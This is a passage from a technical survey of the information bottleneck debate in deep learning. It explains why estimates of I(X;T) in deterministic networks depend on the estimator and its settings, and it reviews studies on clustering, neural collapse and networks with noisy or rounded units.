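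The top row relies on binned estimates in tanh networks, as the 2017 experiment did. A defender of the theory could argue that these estimates do not measure lost information and so do not test the claim, but that argument would also remove the 2017 experiment's evidence for the theory. The bottom row is harder to dismiss because the linear network's information comes from an exact formula. Saxe and colleagues also had a linear network that generalised well without compressing, so the same behaviour on the information plane occurred with both good and bad generalisation.

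Chelombiev and colleagues tested whether compression correlates with accuracy. They measured compression as the drop in the estimate of I(X;T) from its maximum to its value at the end of training, averaged over layers. In hidden layers, compression had no significant correlation with accuracy, either among individual ReLU networks or among the averages for different activation functions. Compression of the output layer did correlate with accuracy, but this is weak support for the theory. The output layer is trained to indicate a class, so its outputs cluster around a few patterns as the network becomes more confident, and the estimate falls.

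Networks that compressed under weight decay also kept improving on new examples, and Chelombiev and colleagues suggested that compression might be one way to avoid overfitting. However, weight decay could cause both effects separately, and an experiment that varies only weight decay cannot rule this out. Gabrié and colleagues found no clear connection between compression and performance on new examples. In their hardtanh network, two layers did not compress at first, yet performance on new examples did not lag behind performance on the training examples.

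Compression, measured by the total I(X;T), is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. Geiger reviewed a larger set of experiments and found the evidence against a causal link more convincing than the evidence for one. It is still plausible that networks generalise better when they discard the irrelevant parts of their input, even if I(X;T) rises. Saxe and colleagues accepted the intuition behind this claim. They limited their criticism to ordinary deterministic networks, and thought the bottleneck principle could still lead to useful training methods for networks with built-in noise or rounded activations.

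## What an information estimate measures in a deterministic network

Saxe and colleagues pointed out that the true I(X;T) is usually infinite in a deterministic network with continuous inputs. A finite curve on an information plane therefore plots some other quantity, and its shape depends on a setting the researcher chose.

### Why the true value is infinite

Suppose X is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and a layer has a single unit with output T = tanh(X). Tanh is always increasing, so each output comes from exactly one input. Knowing which half of its range X lies in gives 1 bit of information, and knowing which of 1,024 equal parts gives 10 bits. T determines which part X lies in, however finely the range is divided, so the information T gives about X is infinite.

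Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that the same holds for a wide class of networks. Their theorem has two conditions:

- At least part of the probability of X must be spread continuously, with a density that is itself continuous over some closed, bounded region.
- The activation function must either have a continuous and strictly positive slope everywhere, or be bi-Lipschitz. Bi-Lipschitz means that the distance between two outputs always stays between two fixed positive multiples of the distance between the inputs.

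I(X;T) is then infinite in every layer for almost every choice of weights, with exceptions such as setting every weight to zero. Tanh and the sigmoid, a similar curve that runs from 0 to 1, both meet the slope condition. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of replacing them with zero, is bi-Lipschitz.

Saxe and colleagues' argument applies only to layers whose representations have a continuous distribution. The theorem also covers layers with more units than the input has dimensions, where the representations lie in a lower-dimensional subset of the activation space.

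I(X;T) can be infinite even when a layer discards most of its input. A single tanh unit that reads a 784-pixel image keeps very little of it, but its single output still has infinitely many digits. The true I(X;T) is the same for this unit as for a layer that preserves the whole image, so it cannot be used to tell which of them compresses more.

The theorem does not cover ReLU or step functions, because their flat parts can leave a layer with only a finite number of possible outputs, which makes I(X;T) finite. But if a ReLU unit is active over a continuous range of inputs, its output usually varies continuously too, and I(X;T) is again infinite. Digital images are discrete, since each pixel takes one of a limited number of values, but Geiger considers a continuous distribution the appropriate model for them because the number of possible images is so large.

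### The dataset as the whole distribution

Researchers can avoid the infinity by treating the N examples in a dataset as the only possible inputs, each with probability 1/N. H(X) is then log₂ N. Most networks give every example its own representation, because the examples are few compared with the possible inputs and most activation functions rise steadily over at least part of their range. I(X;T) therefore also equals log₂ N. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, I(X;T) is 15.9 bits throughout training in every layer that gives each image its own representation.

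I(T;Y) is also constant, since T identifies the example and the example has a known label. All the layers stay at the same point on the information plane unless two examples come to have exactly the same representation.

Amjad and Geiger mainly examined whether the bottleneck objective can train a deterministic network, and concluded that it cannot do so directly. The objective is either infinite or piecewise constant, and a piecewise constant objective has zero gradient almost everywhere, so the training method has no direction to follow.

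They also found that the objective, even when it is finite, does not measure some properties that matter for classification. They constructed pairs of small networks with equal I(X;T) and equal I(T;Y). In one pair, a single threshold on the output separates the classes for the first network, but the second needs a more complicated rule. In another pair, only one network still classifies a slightly disturbed input correctly.

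They advised against estimating I(X;T) when it is infinite, because the estimate then depends more on the estimator and the dataset than on the true information.

### Binning

If p̂(q) is the share of examples whose activations fall in the combination of bins q, the binned estimates are

Î(X;T) = −Σ p̂(q) log₂ p̂(q)

Î(T;Y) = Σ p̂(y,q) log₂ [p̂(y,q) / (p̂(q) p̂(y))].

The estimate Î(X;T) depends on the bin width relative to the size of the activations. Suppose a one-unit layer maps four equally likely inputs to 0, 1, 10 and 11 early in training, and to 0, 0.1, 10 and 10.1 later. The true I(X;T) is 2 bits both times because the four values stay distinct. With bins 0.5 wide, the estimate falls from 2 bits to 1. It stays at 2 bits with bins 0.05 wide, and at 1 bit with bins 5 wide.

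The estimate also depends on the number of units in the layer, because the number of possible bin combinations grows exponentially with it. Twenty units with only two bins each have more than a million combinations. When a layer is wide enough, binning gives nearly every example its own combination, so the estimate is close to log₂ N, where N is the number of examples in the dataset. Geiger cites an image network in which the estimate stayed close to this value in every layer, even with two bins per unit.

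### Kernel density estimates and added noise

The kernel density estimators in this literature measure I(X;T+ε), where ε is the imaginary Gaussian noise, with variance σ² in each unit.

With the dataset as the whole distribution, T+ε is a mixture of N Gaussian bell curves, one centred on each representation. The entropy of such a mixture has no exact formula. Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*, derived bounds that depend only on the distances between the centres. Writing tᵢ for the representation of example i, their lower bound is

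−(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ [(1/N) Σⱼ exp(−‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖² / 8σ²)].

The upper bound is the same expression with 2σ² in place of 8σ². If all the representations coincide, every exponential is 1 and both bounds are zero. If they are all far apart compared with σ, only the term with j = i remains, and both bounds equal log₂ N. Kolchinsky and Tracey proved that the bounds also meet when the representations form tight, well-separated clusters. The bounds are least precise when the distances are intermediate.

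Here σ plays the same role as the bin width in binning. In the four-input example with σ = 0.5, the bounds are 1.32 and 1.82 bits early in training, and both are close to 1 bit later. With σ = 0.01, they stay at 2 bits.

Researchers have not agreed on what variance to use. Geiger reports that Saxe and colleagues used 0.1, Gabrié and colleagues used 0.00001, and another group used 2. He also notes that the upper bound in the experiments of Saxe and colleagues was often below their binned estimate for the same network. Binning can only lose information, so a binned estimate of I(X;T) cannot exceed an upper bound on I(X;T). The two numbers therefore cannot both describe I(X;T).

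### Rényi entropy from a kernel matrix

Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues (2019), in *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Rényi's Entropy*, used a method that does not estimate a probability distribution at all. It begins with an N × N matrix of similarities between examples,

Aᵢⱼ = (1/N) exp(−‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖² / σ²),

where σ is now the kernel width. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N of this matrix are never negative and add up to 1, so the method treats them like probabilities:

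S_α(A) = 1/(1 − α) · log₂ Σ λᵢ^α.

Rényi entropy is a family of measures indexed by α. As α approaches 1, which is the case that Wickstrøm and colleagues used, the formula becomes −Σ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ, the counterpart of ordinary entropy. To get the joint entropy of X and T, they multiply the two matrices entry by entry and rescale the result so that its eigenvalues again add up to 1. If B is the matrix for the inputs and S(A,B) the joint entropy, then

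Î(X;T) = S(A) + S(B) − S(A,B).

Identical representations give a single nonzero eigenvalue of 1 and an entropy of zero. If N representations are all far apart, they give N eigenvalues of 1/N and an entropy of log₂ N. Wickstrøm and colleagues calculated their estimates on batches of 100 examples, so Î(X;T) could not exceed log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

The kernel width determines which distances count as large. For each layer, the width was chosen to make the layer's similarity matrix match the labels as closely as possible, then smoothed over training. As a result, the scale used to measure information about the input X depends on the labels Y.

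With this method, Wickstrøm and colleagues found a fitting phase and a compression phase in a fully connected network trained on MNIST, with both tanh and ReLU activations. They also applied it to VGG16, a 16-layer image network, trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Several layers showed compression in estimates from the training images, but only the output layer did in estimates from the test images. In the MNIST network, early stopping, a common way to prevent overfitting, could end training before several layers had compressed. They suggested that compression may be linked to overfitting, the reverse of the original theory.

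They present the method as robust in wide layers because a known bound on its error does not depend on the number of units. That bound applies to α above 1 and covers the error from estimating the population's kernel quantity from a sample. It does not relate the kernel quantity to I(X;T), which is infinite in the tanh network.

### Variational and neural bounds

Variational methods replace an unknown distribution with a model and use the fact that the wrong model can only move the result in one direction. For the target,

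I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log₂ q(Y|T)],

where E is the average over examples and q is any classifier that predicts Y from T. A better classifier gives a higher bound. The same formula with X in place of Y needs a model that reconstructs the input. Geiger describes a study that used an image generator for this purpose, and its researchers acknowledged that they were measuring only the information usable for recovering the images. The model's ability determines the answer.

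An upper bound on I(X;T) requires a layer that is random by design. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain how to obtain it by replacing the unknown distribution of T with a fixed reference r:

I(X;T) ≤ E[D(p(t|X) ‖ r(t))].

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and r is often a standard Gaussian. If the layer adds a small amount of Gaussian noise to each unit, reducing the noise's standard deviation by a factor of ten raises the bound by about 3.3 bits per unit. An ordinary tanh layer adds no noise, so the bound is infinite and therefore uninformative. A poor match between r and the actual distribution of T also makes the bound too high.

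The neural estimator MINE trains a second network f to tell real pairs of input and representation from randomly matched pairs. It maximises

E_real[f(X,T)] − ln E_matched[exp f(X,T)].

This is a lower bound on I(X;T) in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The estimate depends on the form and training of f, the number of samples and any added noise. Geiger compares two studies that used MINE. One found compression in the deep layers of an image network from the first epoch. The other added noise with a variance of 2 to a smaller network's representations and found compression only with weight decay.

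### Why two charts cannot contradict each other

The table applies several of these measures to the four-input example. The noise rows show the upper bound, and the kernel row assumes that the inputs themselves are far apart.

| Measure, in bits | Values 0, 1, 10, 11 | Values 0, 0.1, 10, 10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| True I(X;T) | 2 | 2 |
| Bins 0.05 wide | 2 | 2 |
| Bins 0.5 wide | 2 | 1 |
| Bins 5 wide | 1 | 1 |
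| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.01 | 2 | 2 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.01 |
| Rényi entropy, kernel width 1 | 1.90 | 1.05 |

Three of the measures fall and three stay level, and all six are calculated correctly. Two researchers could therefore publish charts of the same training run, one with a compression phase and one without. The charts would have the same axis labels but show different quantities.

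Geiger therefore argues that claims based on information planes can conflict only if they come from the same estimator. The example shows that the estimator's settings must match too. They differed in much of the exchange about ReLU, where one side used fixed bins and the other rescaled the bins for every layer and epoch. When two estimators both show a fall, they may be responding to the same movement of the representations, but their agreement does not confirm that the network lost information.

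### Why estimates can violate the data processing inequality

The true information about the input X cannot increase from one layer to the next, but estimates of it often do. Suppose a layer gives four equally likely inputs the values 0, 0.1, 10 and 10.1, and the next layer multiplies those values by ten. With bins 0.5 wide, the estimate rises from 1 bit to 2, although the second layer adds no information.

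The inequality applies to a chain in which each step depends only on the result of the one before. The second layer takes the exact activations of the first as input, while the estimate for the first layer uses only the bins those activations fall in. The binned first layer is therefore not a step in the chain, and the inequality does not apply to it.

Geiger describes a network whose first four hidden layers had 12, 3, 2 and 12 units. The estimate for the fourth layer exceeded the estimate for the third throughout training, because 12 units offer far more combinations of bins than 2. In a network that narrows from 10 units to 3, like the one in the 2017 experiment, estimates can fall with depth, as expected, but only because later layers have fewer combinations. If saturation leaves only the two end bins of each unit in use, the estimate can be at most 10 bits for 10 units and 3 bits for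 3 units.

Estimates can also break the rule that a representation has at least as much information about X as about Y. This happened in the output layer of some networks that Wickstrøm and colleagues studied using different kernel widths for inputs and labels.

Wickstrøm and colleagues regard agreement with the data processing inequality as a sign of a good estimator. On average, their estimator satisfied the inequality in every layer of the MNIST network and all but one layer of VGG16. This is weak support for the estimator, since narrowing layers can also make estimates fall with depth. If each layer kept the examples distinct, the true information values on the dataset would be equal across layers, so a steady fall with depth would be an error.

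### When there are too few samples

When activations are discrete, I(X;T) is no longer infinite, but estimating it from samples is still a statistical problem. In a binary network, whose units output only 0 or 1, I(X;T) is the entropy of the layer's pattern of zeros and ones. Researchers can estimate it by counting how often each pattern occurs and applying the same formula as for binning, without having to choose bins.

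Nothnagel and Geiger tested this estimate on artificial data with a known entropy. They drew 1,000 samples of up to 20 independent bits and repeated the experiment 20 times. For 20 fair bits, the true entropy is 20 bits, but the estimate stopped near log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. There are more than a million possible patterns, so nearly every sample was different and was assigned a probability of about 1/1,000. The estimate began to fall short at about 7 or 8 bits, well below this ceiling.

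A layer can lose a lot of information while the estimate stays close to its ceiling. If the true entropy fell from 20 bits to 12, leaving 4,096 equally likely patterns, 1,000 samples would still contain few repeats, so the estimate would drop by only about a quarter of a bit.

The number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to k²/log² k, where k is the number of possible patterns. From this, Nothnagel and Geiger derived limits of about 7 binary neurons for 800 samples, a typical validation set size for the 2017 task, and 10 for 10,000 samples, the size of the MNIST test set. They kept to layers of about this size when they interpreted the 375 binary networks they trained.

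Earlier studies far exceeded these limits. One used 60,000 images to estimate the entropy of layers with 20 binary units, which have about a million possible patterns. The 2021 study that calculated information exactly in networks with rounded activations used 8 bits per unit. Nothnagel and Geiger estimate that a layer of eight such units would need about 10³⁵ samples. A layer that uses only a few of its possible patterns needs fewer samples, but researchers do not know in advance whether a layer does so. The objection concerns inferences from a sample to a larger population, so it does not apply when researchers count every possible input, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did with their 4,096 input patterns.

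Adding noise to the network gives the information a real finite value, but that value can still be hard to estimate. Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation*, call I(X;T) "vacuous" in deterministic networks and study networks in which every neuron adds Gaussian noise as part of its normal operation. They proved that, in the worst case, the number of samples any good estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of units, though more slowly when the noise is stronger. Real layers may need fewer samples.

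### A limit on guaranteed lower bounds

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that applies to every method. Suppose a method takes N samples and returns a number that, whatever the distribution, is no higher than the true mutual information with at least 99 per cent probability. For any N of 50 or more, the number it returns is then at most

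2 ln N + 5 nats

with at least 96 per cent probability, however large the true value is. For 60,000 samples, this is about 39 bits.

The proof compares a variable that has very high entropy with a second one that looks like it in a sample. The second variable keeps the first's most likely values and replaces all the rest with a fixed multiple of N² equally likely values. Its entropy is only about 2 ln N nats plus a constant. But N samples will rarely contain any of the replacement values twice, so the pattern of repeats looks the same for both variables. A method that must not overestimate the second variable's entropy therefore has to return a low estimate for the first as well.

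To show that a layer's information has fallen from 120 bits to 100, researchers would first have to show that it was above 100. By this theorem, a guaranteed lower bound that high would need more than 90 trillion samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states that, in general, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the mutual information.

For the type of bound used by MINE, McAllester and Stratos give a simpler argument that lowers the limit to ln N. The second term in MINE's formula averages an exponential, so very rare pairs can dominate it. An event with probability 1/N has at least a one in four chance of not appearing in N samples, and a guaranteed bound has to allow for such an event. The original MINE paper claimed that far fewer samples are enough, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in its proof.

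They also compared estimators on Gaussian data with a true value of 106.3 nats, using batches of 128 samples and tuning each estimator with knowledge of the true value. MINE reached 34.6 nats, and an estimator that cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size reached 4.85. Their own method, which estimates two entropies and subtracts one from the other, gave 104.2. The theorem does not apply to this method because it guarantees neither a lower nor an upper bound. The test also suited the method, which modelled the data with Gaussian or similar distributions. In a deterministic layer with infinite I(X;T), the method would still have no finite value to approach.

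### What the estimates are still good for

Estimates of I(T;Y) are more reliable, because the true value cannot exceed H(Y). With suitable bins and enough samples, researchers can estimate it well, and a fall in the estimate on validation data can reveal overfitting. They can also check the estimate against the network's accuracy. Geiger cites an MNIST network with a reported accuracy of 96.93 per cent and an estimated I(T;Y) of about 1 bit in its last layer. Accuracy that high on ten equally common digits requires about 3 bits, so the estimate was clearly wrong.

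Estimates of I(X;T) can describe real information in networks with built-in noise or discrete activations if the layers are small enough for the N available samples. An estimate close to log₂ N suggests that the sample is too small.

In ordinary deterministic networks, a researcher can use the same estimator and setting to compare layers of the same width, or one layer at different times. Repeating the calculation with several bin widths or noise levels shows the distances at which representations merge. Geiger considers this a valid way to use the information plane to summarize how the representations are arranged in space.

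## Compression read as clustering

A third position in the dispute is that the falling curves of 2017 are a real observation but not evidence of lost information. On this view, training moves the representations of similar inputs closer together, and the estimators respond to that movement. To test this, researchers need networks in which I(X;T) is finite, so that they can compare it with how closely the representations cluster.

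### Networks with built-in noise

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the output of every hidden unit and passed the noisy output to the next layer. This noise is part of the network during training, whereas the noise in kernel density estimates is assumed only for the estimate. The added noise makes I(X;T) finite and dependent on the weights.

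A little noise hardly affects such a network's performance. On MNIST, a convolutional network averaged 50 validation errors without noise, 51 at σ = 0.1, 86 at σ = 0.2 and 2,200 at σ = 0.5.

Their estimator uses the identity I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X), where h is the entropy of a continuous variable. For h(T), they pass every example through the network, record the layer's activations just before its own noise is added, and place a Gaussian bell curve on each recorded point. For h(T|X), they pass a single input through many times, because noise in the earlier layers sends it to slightly different points, and then average over inputs. If activations stay between −1 and 1, the expected error for a layer of d units and n samples is at most

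(8cᵈ + d log(1 + 1/σ²)) / (4√n),

where c is a constant. To guarantee an error below about 0.8 nats in their main experiment, they would have needed 4 billion samples. They used 4 million, after checking that more samples did not change the results.

### Points of the same class draw together

A single noisy tanh neuron shows how clustering reduces information. Goldfeld and colleagues trained it on four inputs, with −3, −1 and 1 in one class and 3 in the other. For an input X, its output was roughly tanh(w(X − 2.3)) plus noise with standard deviation 0.01. Training increased the weight w from zero and kept the steep part of tanh near X = 2.3, between the two classes.

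At w = 0.3, the outputs before noise are −0.92, −0.76, −0.37 and 0.21. They are far apart compared with the noise, so T identifies the input and I(X;T) is 2 bits. At w = 1, the first two outputs are both close to −1 and the noise hides the difference between them, so I(X;T) falls to about 1.5 bits. At w = 3, all three inputs of the first class give outputs close to −1, and I(X;T) falls to 0.81 bits, the entropy of the class label.

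The noiseless tanh neuron discussed earlier saturated in the same way but lost no information, because its outputs stayed distinct. This neuron does lose information when it saturates, because the noise is part of the neuron.

Goldfeld and colleagues saw the same thing when they added noise with σ = 0.005 to the tanh network from the 2017 experiment. The fifth layer has three units, so its representations can be drawn as points in a cube. Early in training, the points spread out along a curve and I(X;T) rose. From about epoch 80 they formed clusters, mostly of the same class, and I(X;T) dropped. It dropped further as saturation pushed the clusters into opposite corners. The binned entropy of each layer changed in a similar way, although its values were different. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the binned charts of deterministic networks had been tracking clustering.

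Clustering can also occur without saturation. A linear version of the network lost information because it projected the inputs onto fewer dimensions, where they formed clusters. The ReLU version showed almost no compression because only negative values merged at zero, while positive values kept spreading out.

With stronger noise, the tanh network still formed clusters, but I(X;T) fell only slightly. The noise had already blurred neighbouring points together before the clusters tightened, so the tightening removed little further information.

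### Removing the clusters

Goldfeld and colleagues tested whether clustering caused the compression by retraining the noisy tanh network while keeping its weights nearly orthonormal. After each ordinary training step, a second adjustment pushed the rows of every weight matrix towards length one and right angles to each other. This stopped the weights from growing, so most units never saturated. No tight clusters formed, and apart from small fluctuations at the start, I(X;T) did not fall.

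The network without compression classified 98 per cent of test patterns correctly, against 97 per cent for the network with compression. The test loss (the training objective measured on new examples) rose only in the compressing network, starting at about epoch 3,200, while the fourth and fifth layers were still compressing. The difference in accuracy is small, and constraining the weights may improve generalisation for other reasons. Still, the comparison is further evidence that generalisation does not require compression, here in networks where I(X;T) is finite.

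Binning failed to detect clustering in a noiseless convolutional network trained on MNIST, because the estimate stayed close to its maximum in every layer throughout training. Simpler measurements did detect it. Most individual units in the third layer lost entropy during training, and in the third and fourth layers, distances between images of the same digit separated clearly from distances between different digits after one epoch. A flat line on an information plane therefore does not show that the representations have stopped changing.

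### Twenty studies in one table

Geiger tabulated 20 information-plane studies by whether they saw compression and what they claimed about its effect on generalisation. Combining his two columns gives these counts:

| Compression | Studies | Causes generalisation | Does not | Claims both ways | No claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Not seen | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Mixed results | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
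| Total | 20 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 11 |

Of the six studies that found compression, only the 2017 paper claimed that it helps networks generalise. The studies can't be counted as answers to a single question, because even these six used different methods (binning, hashing, nearest neighbours, variational bounds and MINE).

Geiger explains the disagreement by arguing that the information plane often shows geometric compression, which can be either clustering or shrinking. He illustrates the difference with 512 examples in four equal classes, placed on a grid of bins. When each class is spread over several bins, the estimates are about 4 bits for I(X;T) and 2 bits for I(T;Y). If each class then tightens until it fits in its own bin, I(X;T) falls to 2 bits and I(T;Y) stays the same, so the layer moves straight to the left in the plane. If the whole arrangement instead shrinks until everything fits in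 one bin, both estimates fall to about zero, although the classes keep their relative positions.

Geiger claimed only that shrinking or clustering is consistent with the compression seen in most published information planes. Goldfeld and colleagues went further, calling clustering "the common phenomenon of interest" in training. Geiger noted that convolutional layers seem to keep every example distinct throughout training. From this and the weak evidence of a link between compression and generalisation, he concluded that a good classifier's representation does not need to be a minimal sufficient statistic.

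### Neural collapse and sudden generalisation

Image classifiers often continue training after they have classified every training example correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) that the last hidden layer's representations of each class then converge on one point, the class mean, and the class means move as far apart as possible. They called this neural collapse.

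Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence*, used it to explain both the late fall in I(X;T) and grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly generalises. They traced both to a fall in within-class variance V, the average squared distance between a representation and its class mean. They first divided all representations by the greatest length among them, so that shrinking them all by the same factor would not reduce V. The average is over all possible inputs, including those outside the training set.

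One theorem limits the errors on new inputs. The chance that the network prefers class k for an input from class c is at most

1 / (1 + m²/V_c),

where V_c is the variance within class c and m is the distance from the class mean to the boundary between the two classes. If the mean is on the wrong side of the boundary, m counts as zero. With m = 0.3, reducing V_c from 0.09 to 0.01 lowers the limit from 50 per cent to 10.

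Another theorem limits the information about X that is irrelevant to the label, after adding Gaussian noise to the rescaled representation:

I(X;T) − I(T;Y) ≤ V / (2σ²) nats.

The researchers also choose σ, and halving it quadruples the upper limit. A fall in this limit does not prove that the information falls.

To apply these results, they had to relate V to the variance among the training examples, which is all that researchers can measure during training. They proved that the difference between the two shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples in the class. This result covers representations learned from those same examples, unlike the 2017 input-compression bound. But it includes a factor that contains the product of the weight sizes of all the layers, which can make the guarantee too weak to be useful.

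The last theorem gives upper limits on two training times. If η is the size of each training step and λ is the strength of weight decay, then, ignoring logarithmic factors, the training loss is small after at most about 1/η steps, and the variance among training examples is small after at most about 1/(λη). With λ = 0.01, the second limit is a hundred times the first. Because these are only upper limits, the theorem allows a long delay between fitting and collapse but does not prove that there will be one. Weight decay slowly balances the weights of the last two layers, and once they balance, similar outputs for a class require similar representations in the layer before. The theorem assumes that each step uses the whole training set, so on this account compression does not need gradient noise.

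The timing theorem has demanding conditions:

- The first layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, and from the second layer on the network never widens.
- The activation function is smooth, and its slope never drops below some positive value. This excludes ReLU.
- Training minimises squared error with weight decay, from starting weights that meet a further condition.

The main experiment did not meet these conditions. Sakamoto and Sato trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST digits, with initial weights eight times the usual size to produce grokking. The results were still consistent with the account. Accuracy on new digits rose as the variance among training examples fell, well after the network had fitted the training set. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier.

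Estimates of the irrelevant information also fell, and they fell earlier with stronger weight decay. Some estimates were negative, which the true value cannot be, but a kernel-based measure of dependence declined in the same way. The irrelevant information also fell in ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set with ordinary starting weights.

Grokking did not appear in their convolutional network, image transformer or text classifiers. In the convolutional network, the classes were already tightly clustered when it first fitted the training set, so generalization was not delayed. In the image transformer, variance and accuracy did not move together, and accuracy improved when the variance fell relative to the distance between class means. This is consistent with the theorem on errors, which depends on m as well as V_c. They left out modular arithmetic,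 the usual test case for grokking, because they considered it closer to regression than to classification.

### Generalisation without collapse

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, studied modular arithmetic in a two-layer transformer. Clustering began while the network was still memorising. The flatness of the solution, meaning how little the training loss changes when the weights change slightly, improved sharply only when the network began to generalise.

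Sakamoto and Sato replied that this measure of clustering divides the variance by the distance between class means. The means move apart as the network fits the training set, so the ratio can fall early even if the variance does not. This is a reasonable answer to the evidence on timing.

In a second experiment, Han and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on clustering. After a brief drop, the ratio of variance to distance rose for the rest of training, which means the clusters loosened. Accuracy on new images was the same as without the penalty. The network therefore generalised without tight clusters, although such clusters may be enough for generalisation under the theorem's conditions.

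Collapse on the training set is not sufficient for generalisation either. Han and colleagues point out that a network could collapse every training class perfectly and still send new inputs to the wrong class means. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran reported that in several settings, stronger collapse on the training set went with worse performance on test data. Clustering therefore has much the same problem as compression, because it often accompanies generalisation but a network can have either one without the other.

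### Measuring clustering directly

If the charts show clustering, researchers could measure clustering directly and stop talking about information. One way is to add the variances of two classes, divide by the squared distance between their means, and average over all pairs of classes. This measure needs no bins or added noise, and it works in wide layers where binning fails. Goldfeld and colleagues came close to this conclusion when they wrote that mutual information "merely tracks the same clustering effect", even in noisy networks. They kept binned entropy only as a convenient way to follow clustering. The account of grokking doesn't need the language of information either, since the theorems on errors and timing use only variances and distances.

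Geiger defends the information plane only as a geometric summary. It can help distinguish clustering from shrinking, and it shows whether the classes remain separate at a chosen scale, but a researcher could get the same facts from the distances.

A stronger reply is that information and clustering are different quantities wherever the information is finite. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, including Geiger, 2026) compared the two in about 500 trained networks with built-in noise, covering eight architectures and five datasets. It began with a simple model in which each representation is a point near its class mean plus noise. In this model, I(X;T) is low if the points cluster tightly, but also if the noise is strong, which makes the clusters looser.

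In networks trained on a version of the bottleneck objective, lower information tended to accompany looser clusters. The rank correlation between information and looseness was −0.75 on training data and −0.83 on test data, where −1 would mean opposite rankings. In networks with Gaussian dropout, which multiplies activations by random noise, the correlation was −0.46 on training data and became positive in some settings. If information merely reflected how tight the clusters were, the correlations should have been strongly positive.

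The study's design explains part of this result. In the bottleneck networks, a greater weight on compression increases the noise and lowers accuracy, and networks that fit poorly have loose clusters. Adilova and colleagues also compared finished networks, whereas Goldfeld and colleagues followed individual networks through training at a fixed noise level, so both findings can be correct. The 2026 comparison shows that neither quantity can substitute for the other in noisy networks, but it does not make I(X;T) a valid measure for deterministic networks.

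Information can also explain why clustering stops, while distances show only that it does. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) examines 13 language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the preceding text. Their representations do not collapse, even though such models train on enormous amounts of text. Suppose two contexts both call for a noun, but "doctor" is likely in one and "lawyer" in the other. If the model gave both contexts the same representation, it would have to predict the same probabilities for both.

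The paper proves that when there are two options, the spread in the directions the model uses to choose its output must be at least proportional to I(token; context | category), the information that the context gives about the token once its category is known. Across the models, the spread of the tokens' average representations within a category followed this quantity, but the total variance, of which that spread is one component, did not. The information here is a property of the text to be predicted, not an estimate from the network's activations, so the objection that it only measures clustering does not apply.

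## Whether compression occurs and helps when the information is finite

Adding noise to a network, or restricting each unit to a small number of possible outputs, makes I(X;T) finite. In such networks, a fall in the true I(X;T) is a real loss of information, so it makes sense to ask again whether they compress and whether compression helps them generalise.

### Random, binary and rounded units

Nguyen and Choi (2019), in *Markov Information Bottleneck to Improve Information Flow in Stochastic Neural Networks*, studied networks whose units have random outputs. In one version, each unit outputs 1 with a probability that depends on its weights and the layer below, and otherwise outputs 0. Geiger reports their results for a network with four hidden layers of 10, 8, 6 and 4 such units, trained on the 2017 task. I(X;T) started low and rose throughout training, more slowly in the deeper layers.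 It did not fall even when the training objective included a version of the bottleneck trade-off, which penalises information about the input.

I(X;T) starts low because a unit with weights near zero outputs 0 or 1 with almost equal probability, whatever the input. If a unit copies one random binary digit correctly with probability p, it carries 0.03 bits about the digit at p = 0.6, 0.53 bits at p = 0.9 and 0.92 bits at p = 0.99. Training has to make the units more reliable before they can carry much information, so I(X;T) almost has to rise at first.

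Raj, Nayak and Kalyani used deterministic networks whose weights and hidden activations were all +1 or −1. According to Geiger, the layers gained information about Y and lost information about X at the same time, with no separate compression phase. Some layers were too wide for the number of images available, so how much information about X they lost is uncertain. Raj, Nayak and Kalyani also trained on random labels and concluded that binary networks cannot overfit. Geiger disagrees and expects larger binary networks to overfit.

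The networks that Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen trained for *Information Bottleneck* are closer to the ones in the original dispute. During training, these networks rounded every activation to one of 256 levels. Each layer passed only the rounded values to the next, so the information calculated from those values was the information the network had.

In 50 runs of the 2017 task with tanh and 50 with ReLU, the output layer compressed with both activations. Among the hidden layers, only the last one in the tanh networks compressed, after a fitting phase briefly interrupted by an early compression. In the ReLU networks, I(X;T) in the last hidden layer rose slightly after about 1,800 epochs. The lack of compression in the ReLU hidden layers agrees with Saxe and colleagues' result, and binning cannot explain it.

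The result still depends on how coarse the rounding is. With 32-bit activations, the layers lost almost no information. With only 16 levels, more layers lost information and the charts looked like the earlier binned ones, but the networks also fitted the data less well. Lorenzen and colleagues acknowledged the objection that they had only moved the rounding elsewhere. But their rounding affects what the network can compute, unlike bins chosen by a researcher.

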